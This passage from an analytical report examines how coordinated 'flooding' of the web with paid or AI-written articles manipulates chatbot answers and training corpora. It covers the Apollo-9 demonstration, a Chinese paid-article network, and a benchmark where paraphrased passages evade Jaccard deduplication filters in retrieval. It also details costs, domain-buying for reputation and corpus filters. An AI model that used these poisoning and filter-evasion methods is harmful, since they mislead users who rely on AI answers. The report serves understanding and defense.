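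| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44.9% | 2.6% |

Optimization can therefore still have a large effect on some current systems. It can also fail, as it did with Claude, which usually put CORE's page last. CORE had an advantage on ChatGPT because the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve the pages that lost.

The gains were unstable for individual products. Any two of the three search systems agreed on the best page for only 49% to 66% of the brands. Listing the same addresses in the opposite order raised CORE's success rate on ChatGPT from 73.8% to 93.8%. Because the systems received the addresses, the study doesn't show whether optimization helps a page get found.

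The methods also rewrote the customer reviews on each page, which an honest seller could not do. Much of what researchers call optimization would be false advertising if a real company did it. A program that checked the product descriptions against the specifications flagged all 80 descriptions produced with the statistics method, whose instructions allow hypothetical data.

### Where optimization becomes flooding

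A company that improves its own page is still one source under one name. If it pays for fifty articles under fifty names, it is, in Douceur's terms, one entity with fifty identities, and if it hides the payment to influence chatbots, it is flooding.

Payments to real publishers are harder to classify. Suppose a bicycle maker pays ten established websites to include its bike in their lists of the best bikes. The websites have separate owners, and each may write its own text. But if they recommend the bike because of the payment, their agreement is no more evidence of quality than one advertisement. Readers can discount the recommendations if the sites label the payment, but otherwise the sites appear to be ten independent sources.

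### One page about hot dogs

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website ranking the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that he had made up. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so his page filled a data void.

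Germain used a single page under his own name, so this was not flooding. The speed shows that the claim came through search.

Copies of the claim may have mattered once Germain had a competitor. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider declared herself the champion in an article, but the chatbot she was targeting still chose Germain. He thinks this was because his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC report said it was false. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but if he is right, an article that debunks a claim can help it in the same way as one that endorses it.

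Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When his interviewer later searched Google for the traffic police who were best at hula-hooping, the AI summary still described officers Germain had invented in another article.

### An invented watch in a real market

In a demonstration for the annual consumer-rights program on China's state television, broadcast on 15 March 2026, two AI models recommended a nonexistent wristband, the Apollo-9, after about ten fake articles on it were published. China Media Project (2026) reports that an industry insider, working at the broadcaster's request, used software called the Liqing GEO Optimization System, which anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, the software automatically published expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback for the wristband.

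TechRepublic writes that chatbots began to recommend the device within hours, while Caixin Global gives the time as days.

This was a harder test than Germain's because the Apollo-9 had to compete with many other fitness trackers and many reviews of them. It also fits the definition of flooding, since one person was behind reviews that seemed to come from experts and customers. But it was a staged demonstration of a single success, so it doesn't show how often such campaigns work.

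City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) reports that firms promise clients a prominent place in AI answers for a fee. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites an estimate that China's market for generative search optimization reached 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025. The figure covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show how much clients spent on flooding.

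### A commercial network and the answers that cite it

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one such service from its accounts to the answers that cite them. They first paid a vendor for two articles about a company that didn't exist. They collected the names of other clients from the accounts that published these articles, then searched three Chinese content platforms for those names to look for more coordinated accounts. They counted an account as coordinated if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two others.

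They found 3,755 accounts and analyzed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Only the two articles they bought are certain to have been paid for. In a sample checked by hand, the method correctly accepted 60 of 65 network accounts but also accepted five of seven ordinary ones. But the search missed any account that never put one of the names in a title.

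The accounts look like news outlets or experts, but on the video platform Bilibili the median account has nine followers. For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles under 716 titles. Many of the articles described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated the hierarchy in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

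Tang and colleagues then put nine shopping questions to nine assistants and checked the cited pages against three increasingly loose criteria:

| What counts as a network page | All nine assistants | Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network account wrote it | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| The above, plus apparent copies on other sites | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| The above, plus any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% |

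The last row includes genuine news and reviews, so the true share is probably closer to 7% than to 20%. The ChatGPT figures come from older models accessed through a developer service, so they don't describe the current product.

The platform seems to matter more than the number of accounts. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, one of the three platforms, which is run by Baidu. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 relevant accounts on Baijiahao but 4 of 391 on Bilibili. An account on a popular platform benefits from the platform's standing even if no editor has checked its articles. Assistants outside China also rely on what users post. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions are to user-generated content.

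It is less clear that the articles helped the clients. In a second test, on 14 other clients, the answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading competitor 68% of the time. But clients with more articles did no better than clients with fewer, and a separate test of 40 clients found no relation either. A few well-placed articles may be enough, in which case hundreds more add nothing. Or the assistants may already have had information about some of these brands. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar brands with and without paid articles. Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that the study demonstrates that the placements are effective, but they acknowledge elsewhere that it found only associations.

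Independent information limited the network's influence in one case. Although the network had published articles defending a stock-advice firm, 19 of 25 answers about the firm still mentioned that regulators had penalized it. But when the researchers asked which optimization firms were good, 21 of 25 answers recommended at least one that advertised through the network.

### Lists in which companies rank themselves first

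Many companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own at the top. Germain says that ChatGPT cites such lists in about 44% of cases when people ask for the best product of some kind. This figure seems to come from a study by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025) reports that "best" lists were the most prominent type of page among ChatGPT's sources. Not all of these lists were by companies that ranked themselves first, so 44% is too high for the self-serving ones alone.

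A citation doesn't necessarily help the company cited. Lily Ray, a search consultant, collected Google's AI answers to 100 questions about the best business software on three dates between April and June 2026. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when an answer cited a list whose publisher had ranked itself first, the answer left that publisher out of its recommendations 83% of the time. In those cases, the list mainly helped the competitors it named. Ray has a financial interest in the subject because she sells advice to companies that Google has penalized, and her result covers only one industry and one search system.

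When a company publishes a list that praises both itself and its competitors, it would be sensible for a search system to give the competitors' praise more weight. A company's praise for itself is weak evidence, but it has little reason to praise a competitor. However, the system can discount the self-praise only if it can identify who published the list. It would miss the same list on an apparently independent website, so better handling of openly self-serving pages gives companies a reason to publish under other names.

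### Whether optimization helps users

Optimization can help people find useful pages. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that it can especially help small publishers, because search engines rank sites with many links higher. When they added citations to all of Google's top five results at once, the fifth result's visibility in AI answers rose by 115.1% and the first result's fell by 30.3%. In *CCTV Exposes False GEO, Market Reshuffle!*, Tezign, which sells optimization services, distinguishes "toxic" mass publication of false claims from helping AI systems recognize a brand accurately.

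The argument is sound for an accurate page published under its owner's name. A page that cites its sources is easier to check, and a small shop may well deserve more attention than it gets. But because the shares of an answer add up to 100%, a page can gain share only at the expense of others. Users benefit only if the fifth result was better than the first, and Aggarwal and colleagues did not measure whether it was.

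Critics reply that an AI answer hides competing sources. On a page of results, a user can see ten publishers and notice that one is praising itself. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, point out that search engines used to let users evaluate the sources themselves, while an AI summary gives them a single answer. Users can follow the links, but Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in Google's summaries.

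Companies manipulated the old search results pages too. An AI answer can also list several products or include a warning about paid promotion, as Google's did for the bicycle brand. But the defense of honest optimization doesn't extend to hidden placements, because their sellers charge for the appearance of independent support.

### The rules in 2026

Google's spam policies now cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and notes that it applies existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google gave the same explanation.

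One of those rules, on "scaled content abuse", nearly describes flooding. It prohibits generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, and one of its examples is creating several sites to hide the scale of the operation. Another rule forbids publishing on a site mainly to exploit its good ranking, but it exempts sites designed for users' posts. The first rule would therefore have to cover a network like the one Tang and colleagues studied.

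Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results. This affects Google's own AI answers, but it doesn't bind other companies' chatbots or remove text from a training corpus. Enforcement also takes time. In October 2026, Google's John Mueller said the company's systems would eventually catch up with tactics such as self-serving lists (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*).

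China treats hidden promotion as a consumer-protection problem. Tang and colleagues explain that its Advertising Law requires advertisements to be identifiable, and that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to unlabeled promotion online. A paid article without a label can break the rule even if it is accurate. After the March broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against AI misuse, and a September bulletin named malicious optimization as a form of data poisoning.

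The publicity seems to have changed the network's articles more than its size. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall. The broadcast had featured ranked lists, and on the network's main Bilibili accounts, rankings fell from 50% of titles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a shopper's question became more common. In early September, the bicycle campaign switched within days from rankings to other kinds of article. Some of these warned readers not to trust rankings or AI answers, then gave the client's "real" position.

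## The falling cost of producing many apparent sources

The campaign for the Chinese bicycle brand could switch to new kinds of article within days, probably because new articles cost it so little. Cost matters in any Sybil attack, since an attacker can have only as many false identities as he can pay for. For a flood that uses $S$ sites and $A$ articles, the cost is roughly

$S(d + r) + A(t + v)$

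where $d$ is the price of a domain, $r$ is the cost of giving a site some reputation, $t$ is the cost of an article's text, including any translation, and $v$ is the cost of making that text differ from the other articles. AI has made $t$ and $v$ very small. It has done much less to $d$ and $r$, which limit how many separate sources the flooder can seem to have.

| Part of an apparent source | Before language models | Now |
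|---|---|---|
| Text | A writer's time, unless copied | About a cent or less per article |
| Variation between texts | A writer's time for each version | About the same as text |
| Translation | A translator's time, or clumsy machine translation | About the same as text |
| Domain | An annual fee, or nothing for a subdomain | Unchanged |
| Reputation | Years of work, or the price of an existing site | Mostly unchanged |

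Varying the text used to be the difficult part of a large campaign. Kunst and colleagues point out that publishing in volume meant using templates, and that the identical text revealed the campaign. A language model can reword the same message thousands of times at almost no extra cost.

Commercial publishers already use AI to produce many apparent sources. Jordaan (2026) interviews Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next who tracks AI-written news sites, in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. Some of these sites translate articles from outlets such as Politico into French. Others paraphrase French journalists' work to avoid being accused of "duplicate content".

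### The price of 3.6 million articles

At 400 words each, the Pravda network's estimated 3.6 million articles a year would come to 1.44 billion words, or about 1.92 billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the price of the false medical articles in the New York University experiment, a year's worth of original articles would cost

$1.92 \times 10^9 \times \frac{5}{10^6} = 9{,}600$

dollars. A model priced at 50 cents per million tokens would bring this down to $960, and one priced at $25 would raise it to $48,000. If people wrote the articles instead, taking an hour over each and earning $20, the bill would be $72 million. The Pravda network, which mostly republishes existing text, has little need to pay for writing at all.

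Someone flooding the web can also avoid paying an AI company by running a model on their own computers. According to OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), the CopyCop operation does this with Meta's Llama 3 models to write for more than 300 sites. The operation still has to pay for computing, but no AI company can shut it out by closing its account.

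Investigators have reported a production cost for only one real network, AutoBait, and it is much higher. AutoBait is a group of more than 200 AI-written sites built to collect advertising money. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that its operators spent less than $2.25 on each article page. At $2.25, 3.6 million pages would cost $8.1 million. But AutoBait's pages were slideshows with generated photographs, so the text was probably a small part of the cost.

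Someone who wants to influence search results needs far fewer articles. Suppose they set up 50 sites with 20 articles each. At $5 per million tokens, generating the 1,000 articles would cost less than $3, while 50 domains at $10 each per year would cost $500, so cheaper text would hardly change the total.

### Ways to get a reputation

A language model can't give a new domain a history or links from other sites, but a flooder can buy a domain that already has them. Many of AutoBait's domains had held legitimate sites until their owners let the registration lapse, so the new operators inherited the old sites' history and traffic. One of the sites was connected to a financial blogger who had died.

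A company can also buy a site that is still running, along with a name that readers and search systems already recognize. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered Content Mills*, report that Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after they investigated its sites.

How much reputation a site needs depends on the system that ranks it. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, websites of unknown origin posed as local news outlets and promoted Democratic candidates in important House races. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers picked up these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

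But Google sometimes sends many readers to AI-written sites. *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), from GESTE, a French association of online publishers, covers 232 AI-written news sites that had done well in Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles, or on Microsoft's MSN portal. In April 2026 the sites had 23 million visitors, nearly 40% of the French population, and more than 60% of their traffic came from Google.

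Those 232 sites are only about 1.5% of the nearly 15,000 that Next has counted. A publisher who can't predict which sites will succeed can launch a great many and keep the few that do, because the failures cost little. Cheap text can therefore indirectly help a publisher get a reputation.

### AI content farms and their aims

NewsGuard calls a site an AI content farm if AI produces a substantial part of its content, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that nobody exercises significant oversight. Neither definition requires false content or a hidden common owner, so a content farm isn't necessarily part of a flood.

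NewsGuard (2026) had found 3,006 such sites by March, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and put the growth at 300 to 500 a month. Jordaan gives a count of 3,749 by July, an increase of about 185 a month. That is well below NewsGuard's rate, although the July figure may have been a few weeks old.

Manach's count is much larger. Waugh (2025) reports in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* that Manach had counted just over 4,000 sites by July 2025, most of them in French. A year later he had counted about 15,000 in French alone, while NewsGuard's list covers 16 languages. The makers of the two lists used different criteria and did not search equally hard, so neither list is a good estimate of how many such sites exist.

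Many of these sites share owners. Fewer than 300 publishers launched more than 75% of the sites that Manach found, an average of at least 37 each. About 100 publishers run more than 20 news sites apiece.

Most of the French sites exist to make money from advertising, according to Manach. Others sell links that help their clients' pages rank higher. Influence operations are also a minority on NewsGuard's list. Of its 3,006 sites, 358 (12%) are linked to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that invents scandals.

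An advertising farm needs human readers and has to earn back what each page costs, so it loses income if advertisers avoid it or Google stops recommending it. An influence farm has a sponsor and can continue without readers, especially if it is written for language models. Measures that drive out advertising farms may therefore have little effect on influence farms.

A language model can pick up falsehoods from either kind. In October 2025, an AI content farm called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola wasn't a sponsor. The story carried advertisements from several large brands.

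### How much of the web AI has written

Estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from a tenth to a half, mainly because they cover different pages.

| Estimate | Pages covered | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 32.8% |
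| Pew Research Center | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, from early 2025 to early 2026 | about 50% |

Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimates that the AI-written share of new articles rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared but has stayed near 50% since about January 2025 (The Star, *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened*, 2026). Graphite also found that AI-written articles do much worse in search than human ones, which may be one reason for the plateau.

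*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives. The share with AI-generated or AI-edited text has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies that it was about 11% then. The share of all pages with such text can keep rising even if the share of new pages with it doesn't, because new pages gradually outnumber old ones.

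AI text is most common on sites with the least reputation, as measured by links from other sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the 90% of domains with the fewest and weakest links, and on 11.6% of pages in the best-linked domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Differences in language, page length and domain type explain little of this gap. The gap fits the idea that AI has made text, but not links, easier to produce. However, most of the poorly linked sites belong to small businesses and individuals, so nearly all of their AI text presumably has nothing to do with flooding.

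Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) also used Common Crawl and the same open detector, yet its figure for English pages is less than a third of Visokay and colleagues'. Their figure is higher partly because they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of all pages, and corrected for AI text that the detector missed. The two teams may also have set different thresholds for calling a page AI-written. Pew's 35% has a different weakness, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages aren't a random sample.

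### How often the detectors are wrong

The open detector, made by Pangram Labs, flagged about 1% of pages that Common Crawl had collected before ChatGPT's release. Nearly all of those must have been false alarms. Pew Research Center compared the detector with Pangram's commercial one on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96% of them, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages were human-written. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged pages equally often, each one passed more than a third of the pages that the other flagged.

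Such errors partly cancel out in an estimate for the whole web, but they make the result for any single page unreliable. Detectors can also do much worse in languages other than English. Binoculars, the second detector that Visokay and colleagues used, caught only 15.1% of the non-English AI text in a multilingual test set. They therefore used it only on English pages, so their figure of 17.0% for non-English pages depends on Pangram's open detector alone.

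NewsGuard also uses Pangram's software, though its analysts check the results. The three sets of figures therefore share a source of error, so their agreement that AI text is increasing is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be. But the increase is so large that detector errors are very unlikely to explain it.

### Finding near-duplicates by their words

A developer who can't tell whether AI wrote a page can still look for pages that resemble one another. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

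$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$

Take the sentence "the old bridge is unsafe and must close" and compare it with three others:

| Other sentence | Shared words | Words in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old bridge is unsafe and should close | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
| engineers want the crossing shut because it could collapse | 1 | 16 | 0.06 |
| the old bridge is safe and must open | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |

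A filter that flags pairs scoring 0.60 or more would flag the first sentence. It would miss the second, which makes much the same claim, and flag the third, which means the opposite. The filter detects shared wording, which was a good sign of copying for most of the web's history because rewording took work.

Real filters usually compare sequences of several words instead of single words, so one changed word alters several sequences. Comparing every pair among the 12.8 billion documents that reached this stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline would take about $8 \times 10^{19}$ comparisons, so filters also need a faster method. A common one, MinHash, assigns every word sequence an effectively random number and records the smallest number in each document. The smallest number in two documents combined is equally likely to belong to any of their sequences, so both documents have the same minimum with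 probability $J$. Repeating this with, say, 100 different numberings gives a good estimate of $J$ from 100 numbers per document. MinHash makes the search faster, but it can't detect a paraphrase that word overlap misses.

### Copies and paraphrases in a search result

In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim measured how paraphrasing affects both filters and a model's answers. For each of 500 questions, they had one set of six nearly identical passages supporting a false answer and another set of six passages supporting the same answer in different words. A filter with a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.60 caught every set of near-copies and none of the paraphrased sets, whose average similarity was 0.27.

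For each question, they then gave a model with 72 billion weights six planted passages, two that supported the correct answer, and two others from the search.

| Model's response | With six copies | With six paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| The planted false answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| The correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Paraphrases made the model give the planted answer almost six times as often as copies did. But copies reduced its accuracy slightly more, so a flooder who only wants to stop people from getting the right answer might not need to vary the text. Some of the answers counted as "other" were probably correct, because the scoring accepted only exact matches with a list of answers.

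The weak effect of copies seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' result for repeated tables, but the tasks differed. Schuster's models had to choose between two claims about invented things, while Lee and Kim's model could decline to answer and may have learned the correct answer in training. Together, the results suggest that identical text can influence a model, but that its effect depends heavily on the task.

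The direct comparison between copies and paraphrases used only one model and a fixed mixture of passages. In a broader test with five models and almost 3,000 questions, the researchers added the paraphrases to a searchable collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. About four of the six paraphrases typically ranked in the top ten results. The models gave the false answer 15% to 22% of the time, compared with about 1% without planted text. All five models are older, and current ones may be harder to fool.

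Producing and checking the paraphrases took about 54 hours of processor time, including work on passages that were later discarded. The researchers kept 17,892 passages. If a suitable processor rents for $2 an hour, each of these cost about 0.6 cents.

### Detection by meaning

A filter can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words, so this method can catch paraphrases. Lee and Kim tried three thresholds:

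| Similarity threshold | Copied sets caught | Paraphrased sets caught | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle threshold looks like a good compromise, but the last column counts pairs and the others count sets of six. Six honest passages form 15 pairs. If one similar pair is enough to flag a set, and the pairs are independent, then the chance of flagging six honest passages on the same topic is

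$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{15} \approx 0.24$

The figure is about 86% at the 0.90 threshold. The true figures may be lower because pairs from the same set aren't independent, but a filter that catches most planted sets could still discard a lot of honest reporting. News would be affected most, because separate reporters often describe the same event on the same day.

Better embeddings might improve the trade-off, but Bara's proof that reports alone can't reveal copying applies to this method too.

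Manach checks whether a site's journalists exist and how much they publish, rather than using automatic AI detectors, which he thinks make too many mistakes in both directions. He also looks up who owns the domain and whether other sites use the same advertising account. A farm that wants advertising money leaves a payment trail. An influence farm without advertisements leaves less of a trail, but its operators still have to register domains and rent servers. Keeping these separate for every site adds to the cost of each new source, whereas rewording an article adds almost nothing.

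## Filtering the training corpus

Manach can look up a suspicious site's owner and journalists by hand, but a developer starting with 252.6 billion documents needs programs that check each one in a fraction of a second. Developers wrote most of these programs to remove junk, so any protection they offer against flooding is a side effect.

### What each filter catches

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI first filtered pages by address, form and language. Ettinger and colleagues report how much of the original collection each filter removed:

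| Reason for removal | Share of the collection |
|---|---|
| Address on a blocklist | 0.9% |
| Very short or very long text | 40.4% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Internal repetition | 12.5% |
| Little left after deleting stock phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
| Not in English | 2.4% |
| Too many odd sentences, such as ones full of capitalized words | 3.7% |

Only the first row has anything to do with who published a page, and it accounts for less than 1% of the collection.

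A blocklist can be very effective against a flood, but only once somebody has identified the flooder's domains. A single entry for news-pravda.com can remove every subdomain in every language, however well written the articles are. It does not remove copies of the articles on other people's sites.

The rules on form catch crude floods, such as pages of repeated keywords, and probably some of the babble that Nepenthes generates, but they have little effect on fluent articles. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, notes that such rules fail to remove text that is grammatical but worthless, including gambling advertisements and pages written for search engines.

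When developers build an English-only corpus, their language identification program incidentally removes the Pravda network's many non-English pages. It leaves the network's English pages in, and developers of multilingual models use the same program only to sort pages by language.

Deduplication works best against large floods of similar text. The Olmo 3 team removed exact copies across the whole collection but looked for near-copies separately in each of 32 parts. If the team assigned documents to these parts at random, fifty near-copies of an article would leave about

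$32\left(1-\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{50}\right) \approx 25$

survivors, one for each part that received a copy. Five thousand near-copies would leave at most 32. A third step looked for passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, that recur in otherwise different documents. This can catch a paragraph of official text that many sites have pasted into their own pages, though none of the three steps is designed to catch paraphrases.

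Ettinger and colleagues note that a page with many duplicates tends to be of higher quality, but their pipeline discards this information. That is fortunate, because if a developer favored pages with many duplicates, a flooder could easily take advantage by making many copies of a page.

### Why a quality score can't detect a false claim

The last filter is usually a classifier that scores each page for quality. A common type learns a number $s(w)$ for each word $w$ from examples of good and ordinary text. In simplified form, a page of $n$ words gets the score

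$q = \sigma\left(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(w_i)\right)$

where $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the most influential words in the classifier from DCLM, an open project whose recipe Olmo 3 largely followed. "Why" and "Answer:" are among those that raise the score most, while "Comment" and "Posted" are among those that lower it. The classifier has learned what a helpful explanation looks like.

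The filtering program gives an article that calls a bridge unsafe nearly the same score as one that calls it safe, since few of the words differ. The score also can't measure independence, because the program examines one page at a time. A page scores the same whether it is the only one of its kind or one of fifty with the same owner.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) used a copy of the quality filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3 to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). That p-value implies that the share of articles below any given score differed by at most about two percentage points between the groups.

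The subject made much more difference. Among opinion pieces in American school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Political text written to flood the web could therefore have had an advantage over honest writing about food.

That filter is old, and newer classifiers learn from other examples. But *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) reviews current classifiers and finds that they too look only at a page's text, ignoring the site and its links. "Quality" in this field means how useful a page is likely to be for training, and a page gets no credit for coming from an established publisher. *AboutMe* (2024) even found that nearly all the filters it tested were more likely to remove organizations' pages than individuals' pages on the same topic.

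Developers with enough computing power may also come to filter less. Mohri (2026) asks in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether they need filters at all, since filtering removes text that a large model could learn from. Looser filters would weaken the protection that filtering accidentally provides.

### TildeOpen's filter for Russian text

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, deliberately filtered state propaganda out of the training data for its model, which has 30 billion weights and covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), who describe the model in *TildeOpen LLM*, know of no earlier attempt to filter propaganda in this way.

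They give two reasons for treating Russian differently. The first is the Pravda network, which they say was apparently built to flood training data, though the evidence for that aim is weak. The second, which doesn't depend on that aim, is that Russia restricts what people can publish. Since March 2022, Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and Russia has also restricted what people may say about LGBT subjects. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so on these topics it mainly reflects one permitted view. The team argues that text in its other languages comes from countries where people can publish competing views.

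In the first of the filter's two stages, the team blocked domains linked to propaganda and disinformation, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions. Some of the addresses came from Latvia's media regulator. The team regards complying with these official restrictions as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the team added a filter based on topics:

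1. A program sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they contained.
2. The team looked at the keywords of each cluster.
3. It marked the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.
4. It removed the documents in those clusters.

The sorting method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The probability of finding word $w$ in document $d$ is then

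$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{k=1}^{200} \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is topic $k$'s share of the document and $\phi_{kw}$ is the probability of the word within that topic. The program adjusts both sets of numbers until they fit the documents. Words such as "army", "front" and "village" often occur together, so they end up with high probabilities in the same topic.

This step removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The final corpus has 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, so if the removed documents were of average length, they contained about four billion tokens.

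The method identifies what a document is about but not which side it takes. An independent journalist's report about a captured village uses much the same words as one by TASS. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 Russian articles about an event, 900 from state media and 100 from independent journalists. If the filter removes 95% of each group, 45 state media articles and 5 independent ones remain, so state media still supply 90% of the Russian articles about the event. The filter does reduce the amount of Russian text about the event relative to text in other languages. Whether that improves answers in Russian depends on how much the model carries over from those languages.

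Deleting a topic can also create a data void inside the model. A chatbot that has learned little about the war from Russian text is less able to check the results of a Russian-language search.

Bergmanis and colleagues offer no evidence that the filter helped. They lacked the resources to train a second model without it, and they did not test the finished model for political bias. The model's good results in grammar and reading comprehension do not show whether the filter worked. They warn that the model's output may still reflect Russian propaganda, and that the strict filtering may have removed ordinary public discussion, for instance in forums.

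Tilde's team explains that standard bias tests don't cover most of its languages and that translated American tests would be unreliable. But the team could have learned something from a smaller experiment that compared filtered and unfiltered Russian text by training an existing model on each. Waight and colleagues used this method to detect an effect of Chinese state news with only 6,400 extra examples.

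### Whose politics the corpus contains

A developer who deletes text about war, history and LGBT people is making a political choice. A Russian censor could use the same program to mark the same clusters and delete the same documents. In *Position*, a paper on how governments and companies can misuse safety methods, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that data filters work equally well for any purpose. They cite a report that Chinese AI companies filter training data for material that violates "core socialist values" and build lists of forbidden keywords.

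The counterargument is that an unfiltered corpus already reflects censorship. Ball and Hackemann themselves note that Western models censor some answers in Simplified Chinese, and they attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the available text. A developer who keeps all of that text accepts this influence, even if unintentionally.

This reply is right that no corpus is neutral, but that supports restoring missing views more than it supports deleting topics. A developer could give more weight to Russian-language journalism published outside Russia and less to state-controlled outlets. That choice would still be political, but outsiders can check who owns an outlet more easily than they can settle whether a subject is too dangerous to include.

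Who can challenge the choice also matters. The EU's General Court upheld the sanctions on RT France in 2022, but no court reviewed Tilde's choice of topics. Tilde did at least publish the categories it removed. Ball and Hackemann define misuse to include control that serves a few powerful actors and that users can neither see nor contest. By that standard, a secret filter with the same categories would be much worse than Tilde's.

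### Defenses that are not yet standard

Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the rest of a page and deleting them or filtering them more strictly. A rule against everything users post would discard a lot of useful text. According to *Predictive Data Selection*, Physics Forums, Reddit and a mathematics question site are among the largest sources of the text that DCLM's classifier selects. A rule that covered only comments under articles would discard less, but neither rule affects a flooder who owns the sites.

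Weighting by provenance, meaning where a page comes from and who controls it, addresses that case more directly. In the earlier bridge example, 90 of 100 passages called the bridge safe until one author added 200 that called it unsafe, and the best prediction for "safe" fell from 0.9 to 0.3. If the developer knows that the 200 have one author and counts them as a single passage, the prediction becomes

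$\frac{90}{100+1} \approx 0.89$

If the developer can connect only half of them, it becomes

$\frac{90}{100+100+1} \approx 0.45$

So even incomplete knowledge of ownership helps. The developer would have to limit each owner's output on each claim, because a limit on each owner's total output would penalize Wikipedia and large newspapers.

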